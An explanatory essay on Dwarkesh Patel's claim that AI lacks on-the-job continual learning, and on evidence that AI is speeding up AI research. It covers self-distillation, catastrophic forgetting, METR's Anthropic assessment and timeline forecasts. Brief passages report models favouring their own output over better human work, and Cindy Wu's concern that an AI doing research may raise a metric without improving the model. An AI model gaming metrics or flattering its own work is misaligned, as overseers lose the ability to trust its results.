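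Long contexts take a lot of memory, though. As a model reads, it stores intermediate results for every token in the KV cache. In Llama 3 70B, Patel's reference model, the cache grows by 320 kilobytes per token. The model's weights take up about 140 gigabytes, so the cache becomes larger than the weights after a little more than 400,000 tokens. Patel estimated that an hour of video is about a million tokens. A video editor who watches 1,000 hours of footage, or about six months of full-time work, would take in about a billion tokens. The cache for that would need 320 terabytes, more than 2,000 times the size of the weights.

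Newer designs store less per token, and no editor needs to remember every frame. But memory use still grows with everything the model keeps, so O'Neill and Partridge (2026) argue in *Continual learning and the post monolith AI era* that lasting knowledge has to move into the weights. Summaries take less space, but they lose detail. In *The huge potential implications of long context inference*, Epoch AI concedes that tacit knowledge is hard to keep in a text summary, but doesn't think this rules out the approach.

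A separate objection is that some things can't be learned by looking them up. *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn*, an online essay, describes a hypothetical model that knows no linear algebra and has a shelf of textbooks in its context. The model has only one pass through the network for each token to make sense of the books, and any notes it writes are just as unintelligible to it on the next pass. A human student would gradually come to understand the books. The model's inability to do so is a serious problem in an entirely new field, but a smaller one in office work, because a company's habits and preferences are mostly new combinations of things the model already understands.

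### Moving a session into the weights

Patel's preferred candidate for making a session's lessons permanent was on-policy self-distillation, in which one model serves as both teacher and student. The teacher has the whole session in its context, and the student does not.

1. The student attempts a real task and writes its own answer. "On-policy" means that it trains on its own attempts instead of copying somebody else's.
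2. At each token, the teacher reads what the student has written so far and gives its own probabilities for what should come next.
3. The training program measures the difference between the two sets of probabilities and adjusts the student's weights to reduce it.
4. After many attempts, the student behaves more like the teacher even though the session is no longer in its context.

Training reduces the sum over all positions t of D(p(yₜ | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁), p(yₜ | c, x, y₁…yₜ₋₁)), where x is the task, c is the session, y₁, y₂, … are the tokens the student writes, and D measures how far apart two probability distributions are. Suppose Patel has spent a week telling the model to open clips with the guest's boldest claim. The teacher might give such an opening a probability of 60% and the student 10%. Training would raise the student's probability without anyone writing a test for good openings.

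That is one advantage over RL with automatic checks. Another is that the student gets a correction at every token instead of once per attempt. Patel also preferred the method to fine-tuning on the session's transcript, because people don't get better at a job by memorising everything that happened each day.

The teacher can only pass on what it learned in context, so self-distillation makes good in-context learning permanent but can't replace it. The teacher's corrections also become less useful once the student makes a mistake, because the rest of the attempt follows a path the teacher would never have taken. Patel thought the teacher could fix this by rewriting the attempt from the error onwards. But *Scaling up Continual Learning* (Malde, 2026) lists divergence between student and teacher among the difficulties that appear on long tasks with many tool calls, which is what most office work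 would involve.

Catastrophic forgetting may be the larger obstacle. A neural network stores its knowledge across shared weights, so training on something new can overwrite something old. Researchers first saw this in small models more than 35 years ago. Patel hoped that self-distillation would avoid forgetting by changing only what the task required, as RL does. But O'Neill said that, in his experience, both ordinary fine-tuning and on-policy distillation cause it after some hundreds of small updates, according to Zhang Yaqi's Chinese-language account, *How far are we from RSI?* He was speaking in the September 2026 discussion with Patel, Millidge and John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines. RL preserves old abilities better because it changes the weights so little, but for the same reason it adds little new knowledge.

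Millidge described a general tension between a model's capacity to change and its stability. If a lab keeps training the same base model, the gains eventually level off and the lab has to train a new one. The three researchers still expected labs to update models more often, moving from every three months to every week, then every day and eventually every hour. They would consider continual learning solved once updates were hourly. O'Neill said that the programming company Cursor already evaluates a new version of its Composer model every five hours and releases it if it has improved.

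But frequent updates to a shared model would not give Patel his editor. Cursor's Tab model, which suggests code as a programmer types, uses more than 400 million requests a day to learn which suggestions people in general accept. Patel noted in June that no company had yet shipped a model that learns different things for different users, because a single user doesn't generate enough data. A model updated hourly could learn what most podcasts have in common without learning what makes his different.

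### Evidence from paid work

Models have meanwhile become much better at real jobs, even though they still lack this ability. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, measures how often AI agents complete freelance projects at least as well as the professionals who were paid to do them. The best agent initially scored 2.5%. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. This sixteenfold rise in 13 months supports Greenblatt's view that other weaknesses were holding the models back, and Lambert's that labs could make rapid progress without solving continual learning. However, freelance projects suit the models because freelancers often start with only a brief and no other knowledge of the client.

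Epoch AI set a different standard in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026). Its staff gave six recent models tasks from Epoch's own work and graded the results by hand against what they expect of an employee. No model met that standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two score about the same on Epoch's benchmark index. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, stuck with their first attempts and had trouble picking out the important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, the weakness in self-assessment that Greenblatt had identified.

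On one task, analysing a data centre, two Claude models reached a contractor's standard but not an employee's. Patel's theory predicts this, since a contractor has the skills but not the months of experience inside the organisation. But one task is very little evidence, and poor judgement would also keep a model below an employee's standard. Neither Epoch's test nor the Remote Labor Index can show which explanation is right, because both score a model on individual tasks and don't measure whether it improves over months with the same employer. To test Patel's claim directly, a company would have to take on a model and a person on the same day, give them the same work and feedback for six months, and compare how much each improved.

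## Whether AI research will remove the obstacle early

Patel could be right about how much the missing ability matters and still be wrong about how long it will stay missing. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of how AI might progress up to the end of 2027, took that position in June 2025. In a comment on the Dwarkesh Podcast site, he wrote that he basically agreed with the essay, and asked why his own timelines were shorter than Patel's.

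Kokotajlo and Patel hardly disagreed on the tax bet. Kokotajlo expected AI to code better than the best people by early 2028, and thought this was roughly equivalent to an AI that could do Patel's taxes. Their one serious disagreement was about continual learning, which Kokotajlo gave even odds of arriving by the end of 2028 and Patel by 2032. Kokotajlo reasoned that once AI codes better than people, labs will find better algorithms faster, which will help them automate the rest of AI research and speed up progress again. An innovation that seems to belong in 2032 would then arrive later in 2028. In 2025, Patel expected nearly the reverse, that progress in algorithms would get harder after 2030.

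Kokotajlo expected gradual improvement rather than a single breakthrough. In *AI 2027*, the lab adds another round of fine-tuning every week, and eventually every day, with a growing share of the data coming from real jobs. He called the early 2027 version "janky", and in the scenario something more elegant replaces it by the middle of the year. But if models start to forget after hundreds of small updates, as O'Neill found, a lab that updates a model daily would run into this problem within a year.

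Greenblatt, whose predicted dates were closer to Patel's, also expected labs to automate AI research before any model learned from experience as efficiently as the best people do. He estimated that a human brain performs about 3 × 10²³ operations in a lifetime, and he expected training runs to use 10²⁷ soon, more than 3,000 times as many. Labs would therefore already have enough hardware to make a model vastly superhuman if it could learn as much as a person from the same experience and the same amount of computing.

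### Why Patel changed his mind

Earlier in 2026, Patel would have said that superintelligence was at least "the better part of a decade" away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, published on 13 November, he thought AI was a couple of years, and possibly a couple of months, from matching the best human AI researchers. He expected superintelligence to follow soon afterwards, by 2030 and plausibly as early as 2027.

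Patel's argument starts with mathematics. In 2023 models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers, and in 2024 they could barely solve any problems from a high school competition. By the autumn of 2026 they had produced hundreds of important results, including the solution to a Millennium Prize problem. Patel attributed this to their persistence and their superhuman ability to connect ideas from neighbouring fields. Two years earlier, he had asked Amodei why models that knew so much weren't making such connections.

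The philosopher Toby Ord objected that proof is only part of mathematics. He saw very little evidence that AI could ask powerful questions or find profound new fields of enquiry. Patel accepted this but concluded that AI had solved a Millennium Prize problem without either ability.

He also argued that Ord's point matters less for AI research. Mathematicians want to understand things, so the invention of group theory was worth more to them than the answer to almost any single conjecture. An AI lab wants a recipe that makes training more efficient or models smarter, and it can use one without knowing why it works. Testing a long list of minor hunches would therefore help a lab far more than it would help a mathematician.

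Patel's example is the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, which researchers described in a 2017 paper. Douglas has an unfinished blog post on how someone could have invented it two years earlier. Many researchers had already seen that attention, one of its main components, could carry information across long sequences and make training easier to run in parallel. A tireless AI that combined known ideas might have found the design sooner.

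The example supports Patel's claim that useful ideas can go unnoticed, but it is one case chosen with hindsight, and it is much easier to see which ideas fit together after somebody has combined them. Failed attempts also use more computation in AI research than in mathematics. A program can check a proof with little computation, whereas testing a new training method takes a training run, and a method that works on a small model may fail on a large one.

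### From faster research to a video editor

Patel stood by his claim about what current models lack. In his replies to objections, published on 24 November, he said AI is still worse than people at almost everything. He called GPT-6 a narrow intelligence that "can't be my video editor", whatever it can do in mathematics. GPT-3 was also narrow, but GPT-6 is far better than it was at nearly everything.

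He expects AI researchers to make as much progress in a single year as there was between GPT-3 and GPT-6. Within a year of some future system, perhaps GPT-7 or GPT-8, labs would have models as broadly capable as people, and these would soon surpass people at everything.

GPT-3 appeared in 2020, so Patel is describing about six years of progress. Those years did not produce a model that learns on the job, and it isn't obvious why another six years' worth of progress would. One possible answer starts from Patel's June 2025 estimate, which gave even odds of solving the problem within seven years. Almost a year and a half of that had passed by November 2026. If he was right about how much research the problem needed, and a lab can soon do six years' worth in one, models should learn on the job well before 2032. On this reading, he changed his mind about the speed of research more than about the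 difficulty of the problem.

The 2030 forecast implies an earlier date for the ability in Patel's second bet, because an AI as good as the best experts in every field would have to match the best video editor. It would have to learn Patel's preferences as an editor does, or work them out some other way. But six years of progress in one year is about six times the average pace since 2020, and nobody has measured a speed-up close to that large.

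### How much faster research has become

The most detailed evidence comes from METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

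METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, and said it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The estimate relies on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025 the score had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4, either because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other developers' models.

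Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. METR guessed that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the current speed-up, and that other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025.

Outsiders can't check that 80%. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR wrote that Anthropic had redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it was protecting information that could help other developers move faster. METR also noted that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. In *Making sense of Recursive Self Improvement* (2026), the pseudonymous writer invertedpassion wrote that Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public and so had an interest in appearing to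 accelerate.

However, the investigators don't seem to have expected this result. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, was surprised that METR's team had not anticipated a substantial acceleration, and noted that Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Mowshowitz added that people outside the labs might have missed the acceleration because released models alone are consistent with steady progress apart from one jump at Claude Mythos. The faster trend becomes clear only when unreleased models are included.

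METR's finding supports Patel's view that AI can speed up research. But METR measured only well-specified tasks, which he already thought models were good at. Faster progress on them doesn't show that anyone is closer to solving continual learning, which a model would need to learn a job.

Anthropic had published its own figures in September in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which set out ways to track how much of the company's research AI does. Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means that the AI does most of a task from high-level instructions while a person supervises. The Chinese technology site ITHome described the method in *Anthropic: Claude Already Leads 26% of Internal AI R&D Work* (2026). Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its work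 records, Slack messages and other documents and sorted them into a hierarchy of categories. Claude then investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude grader rated how automated it was. Claude did none of the work with full autonomy, but it was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of it.

Claude graded Claude's contribution, which is a weakness because models tend to favour their own work. The 26% also measures the share of work done, not speed. If Claude did that share instantly and everything else took as long as before, research would be only about 1.35 times as fast (1/(1 − 0.26)). The true gain could be larger, because Claude also helps with most of the rest, or smaller, because supervising it takes time. Patel cited similar evidence from OpenAI, where the tenth of researchers who used coding agents most went from about $1,000 of use a day at the start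 of the summer to over $7,000 by the end of August. These figures show how much the researchers valued the agents, but don't measure how much faster they made discoveries.

Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (October 2026). Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. One new model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, but the company credited this to more computing power and organisational investment.

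The two companies may be at different stages, which would fit METR's lower figure for the industry as a whole. Google DeepMind's position has also become less clear since the October report. *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, November 2026) reported that Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, had called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains. The October report is still good evidence that a lab can hand most of its coding to AI without its models improving any faster. Kokotajlo's 2025 argument depended on the link between the two.

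### What to measure

In a reply on X to Patel's essay, Cindy Wu wrote that he "conveniently sweeps under the rug that climbing a metric involves defining it". An AI doing research to raise a score may find a way to do so without improving the model, and the lab then has to pay for fixes later. Wu thinks most of the work of building AGI is turning vague goals into measures that are safe to optimise, and finding the data to go with them.

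Patel answered that good measures already exist. One is a model's prediction error on text that it didn't see in training, which is what the main stage of training aims to reduce anyway. He also proposed measures that would apply to any kind of AI:

- how quickly it masters a video game it has never seen
- how quickly it can work out general relativity if its training data stops at the year 1700
- how many open mathematical problems it can solve

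He added that improvements in AI tend to help with many tasks at once. Researchers invented the transformer to improve translation, and it also turned out to be good at predicting text and generating images. They developed reasoning models on high school mathematics and simple coding problems, and the models became useful for other tasks too.

The video game test is the most relevant to Patel's original complaint because it measures how fast a model learns something new. A lab can run it thousands of times, and it would be a fair test of sample efficiency if the games were unfamiliar. But a game shows the player a score, while Patel's editor has to work out what a good clip is from a few remarks and the audience's reaction. Testing on-the-job learning directly takes months with one employer, so it is about as hard to repeat at scale as the business and legal work that Patel had called ungrindable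 in June. An AI researcher would have to rely on quick substitute tests and hope that the gains carried over to the job. Wu's objection is therefore strongest for on-the-job learning, the ability Patel cares about most.

Patel had paid for an experiment on training data, with computing that he estimated cost tens of thousands of dollars, perhaps $100,000. Jerry Han, a student at Princeton, compared training datasets and model designs from 2019 to 2026 and found that better data explained more of the progress than better designs did. The data had improved mainly because researchers got better at filtering text and generating synthetic examples. Machine learning researchers can do this work without expertise in other fields, so Patel thinks an automated researcher could do it too.

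This answers part of Wu's objection. The experiment covered public datasets for the first stage of training, whereas much of what labs now buy is for reinforcement learning. According to invertedpassion, data companies hire specialists, in private equity for example, to design realistic tasks and decide what counts as success. Wu had this work in mind, and AI agents are starting to help with it, including by interviewing the specialists, but people who do the job still judge what good work looks like.

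### The odds at the end of 2026

Lambert (2026), another sceptic, accepted in *Where I stand on RSI* that OpenAI and Anthropic had thousands of agents working fairly productively. But he thought that the competitive culture of AI in San Francisco amplifies any concern, and recalled that the main risks people debated in 2023 and 2024 had not arrived on schedule. He found the move from productive agents to human extinction "very religious". These are reasons to be wary of forecasts from inside the labs, but they don't show that anything would stop research from accelerating. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, the futurist Ramez Naam (2026) was also sceptical. Both men wrote in September, before METR published its assessment. A doubling of one company's pace is stronger evidence of acceleration than the public had then, though it is far short of an explosion.

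Kokotajlo's forecasts have moved both later and earlier since his reply to Patel. In February, *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the AI 2027 scenario's pace, an estimate they later raised to about 75%. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for automating software engineering from late 2029 to mid-2028.

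METR's assessment then shortened his timelines again. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), including Kokotajlo, took it to mean that AI was speeding up progress at Anthropic by a factor of 1.7. (That is about 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale, since 2^0.8 is 1.74.) Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at under 4%.

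All of them now think it likely that a company will have a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows development. They mean AI so good that the company would rather rely on it alone than on the best human researchers without AI. They reached this view by extending several trends. Extending the recent trend in AI's research judgement in a straight line gives the second half of 2027, extending Anthropic's automation figures gives late 2027, and extending staff's own estimates of how much AI helps them gives mid-2028. They also put the chance of AI that can automate all white-collar work before 2028 at 35% to 65%. Such an AI would either learn on the job or no longer need to, about five years before the date by which Patel gives even odds of AI that learns on the job.

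Most of these methods extrapolate from the same year of unusually fast progress at one company, so they are not independent. The forecasters' main model had also just been badly wrong, which is a reason both to change it and to trust its new output less. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50% and worried that some people were overreacting.

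Kokotajlo discussed his forecast with Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, an episode Patel released on 27 November 2026. Kokotajlo gave a more than 50% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. He still thinks continual learning will come as a by-product. Once labs have automated AI research, he expects limitations such as models' need for so much data to "melt away relatively quickly", leaving AI that learns flexibly from all sorts of experience.

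Erdil put the chance at 10% to 20%, which Patel rounded to about 20%. He doubts that AI researchers with a fixed stock of computing power and real-world data could keep finding improvements large enough to fit, say, ten years of progress into six months. His median date for full automation is 2040. He expects that AI in 2027 will be able to beat any video game on Steam, the largest online games shop, and control a robot that folds laundry at roughly human speed.
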